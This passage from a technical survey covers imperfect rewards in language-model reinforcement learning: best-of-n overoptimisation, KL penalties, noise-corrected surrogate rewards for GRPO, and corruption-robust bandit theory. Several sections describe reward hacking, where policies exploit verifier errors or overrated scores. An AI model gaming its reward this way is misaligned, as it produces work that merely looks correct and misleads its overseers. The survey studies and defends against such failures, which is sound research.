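A designer can also optimise without training by using best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest observed reward. Increasing $n$ makes the optimisation stronger, but this helps only up to a point.

Suppose that 10 percent of responses are good and one in a thousand is bad but gets the highest score. Best-of-n returns a good response if the sample contains at least one good response and none of these bad ones, which has probability $0.999^n-0.899^n$. This probability rises from 10 percent for a single draw to about 95 percent for $n=44$, then falls to 90 percent for $n=100$ and 37 percent for $n=1000$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives this single turning point in general. Its method for finding the turning point, HedgeTune, requires a set of responses with known true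 rewards.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this trade-off into a bound. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the observed reward on responses from the reference model. Let $\mathcal C$ measure how poorly the reference model covers the good responses: it is the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over responses from a good comparison policy $\pi^*$. Up to constants and logarithms, and for rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n loses at most

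$$\frac{\mathcal C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with $\pi^*$, once $n$ is large enough relative to $\mathcal C$. The first term is the risk of drawing no good response, and the second is the risk of drawing one that the score overrates. If the overrated responses in the example have an error of 1, then $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, and the second term reaches 1 at $n=1000$.

With the best choice of $n$, the loss is of order $(\mathcal C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n cannot improve this dependence on $\varepsilon$. No method can guarantee a loss below about $\sqrt{\mathcal C\varepsilon^2}$, however much computing power it uses. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\mathcal C$ near 1, the two expressions are about 0.05 and 0.01.

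Their own algorithm reaches the lower figure by sampling from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. That policy weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives no weight to responses below it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.05, it makes no response more than about 20 times as likely as before, a cap much like quantilisation's. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of the same strength can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy levelled off. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, reach a related conclusion, that adding a penalty to best-of-n amounts to optimising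 against the worst case in a set of possible reward errors.

Best-of-n is nevertheless very efficient at raising the observed reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculate the largest possible gain for each amount of KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to that limit, while GRPO and two other common training methods stayed well below it. They also show that the change in true reward under the optimal KL-penalised policy exactly equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the true reward and the weight $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ divided by its average. A designer with a sample of responses and their true rewards could therefore estimate before training whether a given $\beta$ would raise or lower the true reward. As $\beta$ shrinks, the highest-scoring responses dominate the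 weights, so the change depends increasingly on whether the true rewards of those few responses are also high.

### KL penalties in current RLVR

RLVR recipes from 2025 and 2026 vary in the strength of the KL penalty, and many omit it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists a default strength of zero for GRPO, which saves memory because the software need not load a reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also omitted the penalty to save memory, because the two graphics processors used to train its science and mathematics model could not hold a reference model as well. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a strength of 0.001 for a recipe modelled on DeepSeek-R1 and zero for GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

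Other recent work keeps the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses one that ties the policy to a frozen copy of the starting model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed on tasks where reward came only at the end and was rarely positive. The penalty in that paper tied the policy to the version that had generated the latest batch of data, so it stabilised training but did not keep the policy near a trusted starting point.

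A KL penalty of strength 0.001 puts little pressure on a policy that has found an error in the verifier. In the odd-word example, the two policies in the table differ by 3.5 nats, so the penalty separates them by only 0.0035, compared with a reward of 1 for an accepted response. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the figure but not its order of magnitude. The penalty also contains no information about which responses are right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the penalty limits how much the probability of exploiting the verifier can change from its starting value. That probability is guaranteed to stay small only if it was small in the reference model and the KL divergence is small. Rad and colleagues show that, with random errors, the penalty pulls the overall share of wrong responses back towards the reference model's share.

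The reference model can also help by calibrating the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses it this way in CALIF, a method for training models to follow checkable instructions. With the KL penalty set to zero, CALIF still improved instruction following over the starting model and largely preserved response quality.

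## Random reward flips with known rates, and how to correct them

A KL penalty limits what a learner can do with a flawed reward, whatever the flaws are. If the errors are random flips and designers know how often each kind occurs, they can also replace the observed rewards with values that equal the true rewards on average. Wang and colleagues adapted this correction for reinforcement learning from a method for training classifiers on mislabelled examples, and two later papers apply it to language models.

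### The confusion matrix and the surrogate reward

Wang and colleagues describe the errors with a confusion matrix $\mathbf P$. If the possible rewards are $R_0,\dots,R_{M-1}$, the entry $p_{jk}$ is the probability that a true reward of $R_j$ appears as $R_k$. The matrix is the same in every state, so this setting is much narrower than the no-free-lunch theorem's. A learner that has the matrix can detect the mirror world, where every reading is inverted, and invert the readings back.

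For rewards of 0 and 1, the matrix contains only the two error rates:

$$\mathbf P=\begin{pmatrix}1-\mathrm{FPR}&\mathrm{FPR}\\ \mathrm{FNR}&1-\mathrm{FNR}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The designers replace an observed 1 with a value $u_1$ and an observed 0 with a value $u_0$. Wang and colleagues call the result a surrogate reward. Its average should be 0 when the true reward is 0, and 1 when the true reward is 1:

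$$\mathrm{FPR}\,u_1+(1-\mathrm{FPR})\,u_0=0,\qquad (1-\mathrm{FNR})\,u_1+\mathrm{FNR}\,u_0=1.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $J(u_1-u_0)=1$. The first equation also gives $u_0=-\mathrm{FPR}\,(u_1-u_0)$, and therefore

$$u_1=\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{J},\qquad u_0=-\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

With FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0.3, $J$ is 0.5, so an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.4. A correct response gets 1.6 with probability 0.7 and −0.4 with probability 0.3, which averages 1.12 − 0.12 = 1. An incorrect response gets 1.6 with probability 0.2 and −0.4 with probability 0.8, which averages 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The formula also works when $J$ is negative and fails only at $J=0$.

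For more than two rewards, the designers solve the same kind of equations, and the solution is $\mathbf u=\mathbf P^{-1}\mathbf R$ if the matrix $\mathbf P$ has an inverse. The correction can then change which action looks best. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and a true 2 appears as 0 60 percent of the time, while the other two rewards always appear correctly. An action that always earns 2 has an average observed reward of 0.8, so it looks worse than one that always earns 1. The correction turns an observed 2 into 5 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, which restores the average to 0.4 × 5 = 2. With only two rewards and a positive $J$, ranking actions by their observed averages always gives the same order as ranking them by their true averages.

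Wang and colleagues handle continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals and treating each interval as a single reward value. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalises the confusion matrix so that the observed rewards can stay continuous.

### What the correction costs

For rewards of 0 and 1, the surrogate reward is a linear function of the observed one:

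$$u=\frac{\hat r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

Subtracting a constant does not change the variance, but dividing by $J$ multiplies it by $1/J^2$, which is 4 in the example. The variance rises from 0.21 to 0.84 for a right response and from 0.16 to 0.64 for a wrong one. On the earlier prompt, where a quarter of the responses are right, the surrogate rewards have a variance of 0.88 and the true rewards 0.19. A designer would therefore need about 4.7 times as many responses to estimate the average true reward as precisely as with a perfect verifier.

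Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning on surrogate rewards still converges to the optimal policy, under the usual conditions on its step sizes. They also bound the number of samples it needs. For this result, the learner can ask for a sample of the reward and next state for any state and action. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value in every state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a version of Q-learning that works in $T$ rounds needs a number of samples of order at most

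$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\det(\mathbf P)^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,T}{\delta},$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the factor by which the learner discounts each further step into the future. With two rewards, $\det(\mathbf P)$ equals $J$. Noise therefore multiplies the bound by 4 when $J=0.5$ and by 100 when $J=0.1$. Designers who cannot afford so many samples can train on a mixture of the observed and surrogate rewards, which lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias.

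### Estimating an unknown matrix

Designers rarely know the flip probabilities in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate them during training from repeated reward readings for the same state and action. Their algorithm takes the most common reading for each pair as a guess at the true reward, then counts how often readings differ from these guesses to estimate the matrix of flip probabilities. In a small test where the error rates changed several times, the algorithm tracked the changes by discarding old readings.

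The method works only if each state and action has a fixed true reward. Suppose that the observed reward for an action is 1 in 70 percent of trials. The true reward might always be 1, with a false-negative rate of 0.3, or it might be 1 only 70 percent of the time, with no errors. The readings look the same in both cases. The true reward also has to be the most common reading, and the learner has to return to the same state often enough to identify that reading. In larger environments, Wang and colleagues grouped similar states together, and in Atari games they treated neighbouring frames as one state.

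This kind of voting helps little with a rule-based verifier, which returns the same verdict every time it checks a given response. Designers need another source of information about which responses are right.

### The control and Atari experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks and Atari games, adding the reward flips themselves. In CartPole, an agent earns 1 per step for keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart, until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The flips turned some of these rewards into −1. The table gives average scores for five standard learning algorithms at a flip probability of 0.7.

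| Training reward | Q-learning | Cross-entropy method | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| Surrogate, known rates | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| Surrogate, estimated rates | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

Errors in the other direction never occurred, so $J$ was still 0.3, but the uncorrected agents failed anyway. The average observed reward was 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so an agent that maximised it would drop the pole as soon as possible. The correction removes this constant penalty for continuing the episode, which matters whenever an agent can influence how long an episode lasts. The voting rule alone cannot explain the high scores with estimated rates, because the most common reading at this flip probability is −1 and a majority vote would therefore pick the wrong reward.

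On five Atari games, correction with known rates raised PPO's average score by 70 percent at a noise level of 0.1 and by 120 percent at 0.3. With estimated rates, the gains were 85 and 81 percent. Results varied widely between games, and in Alien, at a noise level of 0.1, correction with known rates lowered the score from 1,835 to 1,737. Estimated rates sometimes did better than known ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this could be because adding and removing noise may encourage exploration, but they trained only three policies per setting. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used small networks and noise that exactly fitted the correction method's assumption.

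### Correction as a larger step size

When a language model trains on groups of responses, the mean baseline removes the constant that misled the CartPole agents. Before any division by the standard deviation, the surrogate advantages are

$$u_i-\mathrm{mean}(u)=\frac{\hat r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\hat r)}{J}.$$

Random flips scale the expected gradient by $J$, shrinking it without changing its direction. The correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which restores the gradient's expected size but also enlarges its random part by the same factor. With $J=0.5$, training on surrogate rewards is therefore the same as training on the observed rewards with twice the step size. If there is a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the correction also weakens it relative to the reward, as though its strength were $\beta J$.

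GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels even this effect. Suppose the verifier accepts 5 of 16 responses. The mean observed reward is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.464, so an accepted response has an advantage of 0.6875/0.464 = 1.48. With surrogate rewards, the same response is 1.6 − 0.225 = 1.375 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.927, so the advantage is again 1.48. A correction therefore has to come after the normalisation or change the normalisation itself.

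El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculate how much of the gradient survives under GRPO. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards for a prompt and $\hat\sigma$ that of the observed rewards, the expected gradient is $J\sigma/\hat\sigma$ times its clean size. For error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this gives:

| Share of right responses to the prompt | 5% | 25% | 50% | 95% |
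|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining share of the gradient | 26% | 46% | 50% | 23% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which normally gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Noise keeps the standard deviation large and removes most of this extra weight, so a full correction for GRPO changes the balance between prompts as well as the step size. It isn't obvious that restoring the balance helps. El Mansouri and colleagues describe the division as a source of bias related to difficulty, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves it out.

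### The forward and backward corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for GRPO. One, the backward correction, turns the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, as the surrogate reward does. It needs both error rates, and its variance grows as $J$ shrinks.

Their forward correction reweights each response's contribution to the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate. One version gives accepted responses a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in the running example. The average weight is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for a right response and 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5, or $-J$, for a wrong one, so training makes wrong responses less likely. These weights equal the observed reward minus 0.7, so they amount to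 a particular choice of baseline, and the expected update points in the same direction as with clean rewards. They also don't require dividing by $J$, and Cai and colleagues found that their forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

To estimate the false-negative rate, Cai and colleagues use an appeals system in which a small language model rechecks responses that the rule-based checker has rejected. For example, the model might accept 12/36 as equal to 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that about 10 percent of rejections go to appeal. If the checker accepts 40 of 100 responses and the small model overturns one of six appealed rejections, about 10 of the 60 rejected responses are probably right. Assuming that all 40 accepted responses are right, the false-negative rate is about 10/50, or 0.2. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how accurately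 the small model judges appeals.

In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the forward correction reached a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the team injected false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over training on the rule-based reward. Uncorrected noise also harmed abilities outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9, a loss that slower learning alone would not cause. Egashira and colleagues nevertheless consider the correction to have the same effect as a change in learning rate, which agrees with the algebra for a single pair of error rates.

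### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards first and then change the normalisation. For Dr. GRPO, they just subtract the mean of the surrogate rewards. For GRPO, they also estimate what the variance of the true rewards would have been, by subtracting the variance that the flips add:

$$Z=\mathrm{Var}(u)-\frac{\bar u\,\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-\bar u)\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{J^2},$$

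where $\bar u$ is the mean surrogate reward. They then divide by $\sqrt Z$ instead of the usual standard deviation. On the prompt where a quarter of the responses are right, the long-run averages give 0.8775 − 0.69 = 0.1875, which is exactly the variance of the true rewards.

The estimate is much less reliable in small groups, and the experiments used five responses per prompt. With the same error rates, $Z$ is 0.48 when the verifier accepts two of the five responses, although the variance of a 0-or-1 reward cannot exceed 0.25. When the verifier accepts four, $Z$ is −0.08. The algorithm replaces negative estimates with a small positive number, and dividing by the square root of that number can make the advantages very large.

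In the first experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues flipped correct verdicts at known rates and trained small models with Dr. GRPO. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| FPR, FNR | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
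| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The team also trained three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on the harder MATH benchmark. Noise lowered their scores by 0.2 to 27.4 points, and the correction recovered 0.5 to 6.7 points. The largest drop across all these experiments was 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at the highest noise level.

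These losses are much larger than the paper's theory predicts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed KL penalty, noisy training settles at a lower success rate than clean training, however long it continues. But at the penalty strength used in their experiments, 0.01, and $J=0.5$, their formula gives success rates too close to 100 percent for the difference to be visible. The measured losses must have another cause, such as training that ended too early or became unstable.

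The gains are also hard to attribute to removing noise, because at the three lowest noise levels the corrected Llama model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the same model trained on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. But for Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies the advantages by $1/J$, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. The AdamW optimiser in these experiments would cancel most of a constant factor on the whole gradient, because it scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A better test would compare the correction with an uncorrected run that has a KL penalty of strength $\beta J$ and a tuned step size.

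Part of the loss may also come from the training setup. The main experiments left out ratio clipping, a standard feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a response. In a 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy was 47.0 percent with neither clipping nor the correction, 52.8 with the correction alone, 53.8 with standard clipping alone, and 58.8 with both. Very tight clipping removed most of the correction's benefit.

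*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power can make up for random reward errors. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected errors and varied the number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap between training with and without errors remained even with many more responses, which suggests that the errors do more than slow learning.

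### From injected flips to real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues then used existing reward models as verifiers and counted any positive score as acceptance. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20 percent of the training problems, or about 1,494 for GSM8K. They left half of the correct solutions unchanged and introduced mistakes into the other half by changing numbers in mathematics solutions or adding bugs to code. The table shows the estimated rates and the change in accuracy from the correction under Dr. GRPO.

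| Reward model | Task | FPR | FNR | $J$ | Gain, Qwen3-0.6B | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (code) | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The largest gain was 15.5 points with injected flips, but with a real reward model it fell to 6.7 on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Errors in the estimated rates probably explain little of this decline. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a wrong estimate of $J$ only rescales the gradient, and they bound the estimation error at about 20 percent for the two mathematics models.

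A comparison under GRPO shows how uncertain the smaller gains are. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with surrogate rewards but kept the ordinary normalisation, which cancels the correction, so accuracy should have matched the uncorrected run. With AceMath-7B-RM it was 73.1 percent, compared with 72.4 uncorrected, but with Llama3.1-8B-ORM it was 72.8, compared with 76.5. They interpret the second result as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. But the two methods are equivalent by their own algebra, so the 3.7-point difference is more likely to be variation between runs. The full correction gained less than 3.7 points with either reward model (2.7 and 2.8 respectively).

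### Errors that vary by question

Using a single pair of rates treats the verifier as equally reliable on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6 percent in the easiest. If a verifier had these false-negative rates, accepted no wrong responses, and rejected 10 percent of correct responses overall, the correction would multiply every advantage by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The hardest problems would need a factor of about 1.96 and the easiest a factor of about 1.01. Under Dr. GRPO, the hard problems would still get only about half the weight they should relative to the easy ones.

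Results from the reward models also suggest that one pair of rates is not enough. AceMath-7B-RM had a higher estimated $J$ than Llama3.1-8B-ORM, so it should have provided a stronger learning signal. Yet both language models ended up less accurate when they trained on it without correction, by 1.7 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Llama. The calibration set may be part of the reason, since solutions with a few altered numbers may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

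If errors depend on the response, the correction can't separate a right response from a wrong one that the verifier always accepts. With the odd-word verifier, an observed 1 stays at 1 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.01, so the correction changes almost nothing. The forward correction also fails when answer keys are wrong, a problem that *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes from mistakes in the checker.

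El Mansouri and colleagues leave flip rates that vary by question or difficulty to future work. By their bound, estimating $J$ to within 10 percent of its true value with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,500 labelled right responses and 3,500 labelled wrong ones when $J=0.5$, and 25 times as many when $J=0.1$. Designers might manage to label that many for a few broad groups of questions, but doing so for each question would defeat the purpose of an automatic verifier.

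## Adversarial corruption with a limited budget

Designers can correct flipped rewards only if the error rates stay fixed and can be estimated. Another line of theory makes no assumption about when errors occur or what causes them. It lets an adversary place errors where they do the most damage and limits only their total size, to a corruption budget $C$. If $C$ is small compared with the length of the run, this limit allows guarantees that the no-free-lunch theorem otherwise rules out.

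### A few early errors

Lykouris and colleagues introduced the model for bandit problems. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sets a probability for each of its $K$ options, and the environment draws a reward between 0 and 1 for every option. The adversary knows the probabilities, the rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds, and it may alter the rewards. The learner then draws an option and sees its altered reward. Each round uses up as much of the budget as the largest alteration to any option, so

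$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\,|\hat r_t(a)-r_t(a)|\le C.$$

Active arm elimination, a standard algorithm for the uncorrupted problem, tries the options in turn and keeps an average reward for each. After $n$ tries of an option, its average has a margin of error of about $\sqrt{L/n}$, where $L=\log(2KT/\delta)$ and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm permanently drops an option once its average falls below another's by more than the sum of their margins.

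Suppose the better of two options gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.5. For a million rounds and $\delta=0.01$, $L$ is about 19.8. Without corruption, the learner drops the worse option after about 500 tries and loses about 200 units of reward in total. Now suppose the adversary changes every reward from the better option to 0. After about 320 tries of each option, the worse one's average reward is 0.5 higher, which exceeds the combined margins, so the learner drops the better one. By then the adversary has used about 285 units of its budget and can stop. The learner never tries the better option again and loses an average of 0.4 in every remaining round, or about 400,000 in total. The corruption needed for this attack grows only logarithmically with $T$, while the lost reward grows linearly.

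Other standard algorithms have the same weakness. *Optimistic* algorithms, which choose the option with the highest plausible reward, also base most of their decisions on a few early trials. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites an attack on algorithms that generalise between similar options. With total corruption of order $\log T$, the attacker can make the learner take whichever action the attacker chooses in almost every round.

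### Wider margins and slower layers

If the designers know $C$, they can fix this by adding $C/n$, the most that corruption can shift an average of $n$ rewards, to each margin. In the example, with $C=285$, the learner then keeps the better option and drops the worse one after about 3,400 tries, for a loss of about 1,400. But the wider margins also raise the loss when there is no corruption, from about 200 to about 1,000.

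Designers rarely know $C$, so Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2 T$ copies of the elimination algorithm at once, which they call layers:

1. In each round, the learner picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$ and lets it choose an option. Any leftover probability goes to layer 1.
2. Only that layer uses the resulting reward to update its averages.
3. When a layer drops an option, every faster layer drops it too.

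The adversary has to alter the rewards before it knows which layer will act. Layer 9 acts in only one round out of 512, so on average it receives about half a unit of the 285 units of corruption, which its margins easily cover. The fast layers may drop the better option early on, but a slower layer eventually overrides them by dropping the worse one. If a layer has dropped every option, the learner takes one that a slower layer has not dropped.

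With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{K\,C\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best option and $\Delta(a)$ is how much less option $a$ pays on average. The learner does not need to know $C$. However, the bound multiplies $C$ by $K/\Delta(a)$, because a slow layer takes a long time to correct the fast ones. If layer 9 needs a thousand turns to reach a decision, about half a million rounds pass in the meantime.

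### Why the loss must grow with $C$

Later work mostly aims for regret of about

$$\sqrt T+C,$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. The $\sqrt T$ is the usual worst-case price of learning without corruption, and the adversary adds an amount proportional to its budget.

No algorithm can avoid the second term. Suppose that one of two options always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but the adversary makes both pay 0 for the first $C$ rounds. During those rounds the learner has no evidence about which option is better. Either could be, and in at least one of those two cases the learner loses at least $C/2$, even if it knows $C$.

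This argument counts true rewards, which are what matter to a designer whose reward channel is faulty. The corruption term can be smaller if the altered rewards are counted instead, as in the classical theory of adversarial bandits. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) obtain a term that grows only as $\sqrt C$ for finitely many actions, multiplied by a factor that increases as the gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks. They also prove that such a term is not always possible with infinitely many actions. In Lykouris and colleagues' setting, the two ways of counting differ by at most $C$, so a $\sqrt C$ bound on altered rewards still allows a loss of order $C$ in true reward.

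### From bandits to episodes

In episodic reinforcement learning, the learner acts for $H$ steps and then returns to a starting state. $T$ now counts episodes. The adversary may alter transitions as well as rewards, so an action sometimes leads to the wrong state.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) proved the first sublinear regret bound for this problem. Arm elimination does not carry over directly, because a learner that chooses uniformly at random among the remaining actions may almost never complete a long plan. With two actions per step and 20 steps, it would produce any particular sequence about once in a million episodes. The paper's algorithm therefore explores optimistically among the actions that its layers have not yet ruled out. It does not need to know $C$, which here is the number of corrupted episodes,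 but its worst-case regret is of order $C\sqrt T+C^2$. For a million episodes with 100 corrupted, this expression equals 110,000.

The next improvement was to stop multiplying $C$ by $\sqrt T$. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, also measure the size of the corruption instead of counting episodes, with separate totals $C^r$ for rewards and $C^p$ for transitions. Their algorithm treats each policy as one option. It never permanently drops a policy, but tries it less often the worse it looks, so a good policy that suffered early corruption can recover. The regret is of order

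$$\sqrt T+(1+C^p)(C^p+C^r).$$

If the adversary alters only rewards, the regret bound is already linear in the corruption. With transition corruption of 100, the bound is about 11,000 over a million episodes. The method is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm for finite sets of states and actions that reaches $\sqrt T+C$ under both kinds of corruption without knowing $C$. This lowers the figure for the same example to 1,100. The algorithm runs several copies of a learner, each built for a different level of corruption, and chooses among them at random. Copies built for more corruption get fewer turns, so they also encounter less of it. If a copy built for little corruption earns significantly less than one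 built for more, there must be more corruption than it was built for, and the algorithm stops using it.

These bounds contain further factors for the number of states, actions and steps. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, show that some of them are unavoidable. Their learner knows the rewards but has to learn the transitions, which the adversary can alter after seeing the state and action. It fits a model of the environment and gives less weight to observations from unfamiliar situations, where a single corrupted observation would have the most influence. When $d$ features describe the transitions linearly, the corruption adds about $dHC$ to the regret, even though the total reward in an episode is at most 1. They also construct environments in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

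$$\frac{(H-2)(d-1)\,C}{64},$$

provided that $T$ is at least of order $dHC+H^2$. The two results match in how they depend on $d$, $H$ and $C$, apart from logarithms and constants. (The same paper covers learning from a fixed, corrupted dataset.) For a language model that writes a single response per episode, there are no transitions to alter, so the results on rewards are the relevant ones.

### An adversary that sees the action

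A factor of $d$ appears even in bandit problems if the adversary acts after seeing the learner's choice. Suppose one of $d$ options pays 1 and the others pay 0. The adversary can wait until the learner tries the good option and then change the 1 to a 0, up to $C$ times. A learner that tries the options in rotation therefore tries each about $C$ times before it sees a reward, and loses about $(d-1)C$. With ten options and a budget of 1,000, the loss is about 9,000.

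An adversary that must commit before the learner randomly draws its action has to use a unit of its budget in every round, including those where the learner tries something else. Its budget of 1,000 lasts only 1,000 rounds, so the learner loses at most about 1,000 before the good option's rewards become visible. Theorists call this kind of adversary weak, and they call an adversary strong if it sees the action before it commits. The weak adversary's budget includes changes to the rewards of options that the learner did not choose, while the strong adversary's budget includes only changes to rewards that the learner received.

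Much of the work on strong adversaries concerns linear bandits, in which $d$ numbers describe each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every action, so trying one action also provides information about others. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, allow the available actions to change from round to round and obtain regret of about $d\sqrt T+dC$ for a known budget. They estimate the weights by a regression in which each observation counts with weight $\min(1,\alpha/u)$, where $u$ is the learner's uncertainty about the action it took and $\alpha$ is a small number. A corruption of size $c$ can then shift the estimate by at most $\alpha c$, in the units in which the algorithm measures its error, and the whole budget can shift it by at most $\alpha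 C$. Earlier lower bounds show that both terms of the regret are optimal up to logarithms.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, October 2026) extends the same rate to a harder problem, in which the weights can also change in every round. It starts from a weakness in the usual algorithms, which compensate for rarely trying an action by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If the probability is 0.001, one unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 1,000. A weak adversary cannot exploit this, because the large shift is also rare and its average effect stays small, but a strong adversary can wait until the rare action is chosen and then corrupt its reward.

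Di and Gu use an estimator whose sensitivity to corruption does not depend on these probabilities. For $K$ actions and a known budget, their regret is about $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$. For general action sets, it is $d\sqrt T+dC$, while the best earlier result was $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. With $d=100$, the first term is ten times smaller. The general result settles how much regret is necessary, but its algorithm is inefficient because it relies on a grid of actions whose size grows exponentially with $d$.

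### When the budget is unknown

Wei and colleagues achieve $\sqrt T+C$ regret without knowing $C$, but He and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. If an algorithm's regret is at most $R$ in every uncorrupted problem, then corruption of order $R/d$ can make its regret linear in $T$. An algorithm with the best possible regret on uncorrupted problems, about $d\sqrt T$, can therefore have linear regret once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt T$.

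The results are compatible because they concern different adversaries. Suppose a learner that loses at most 1,000 in any uncorrupted run of a million rounds could be in either of two worlds. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in both.

| | Clean world | Corrupted world |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of option 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Observed reward of option 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Better option | 1 | 2 |

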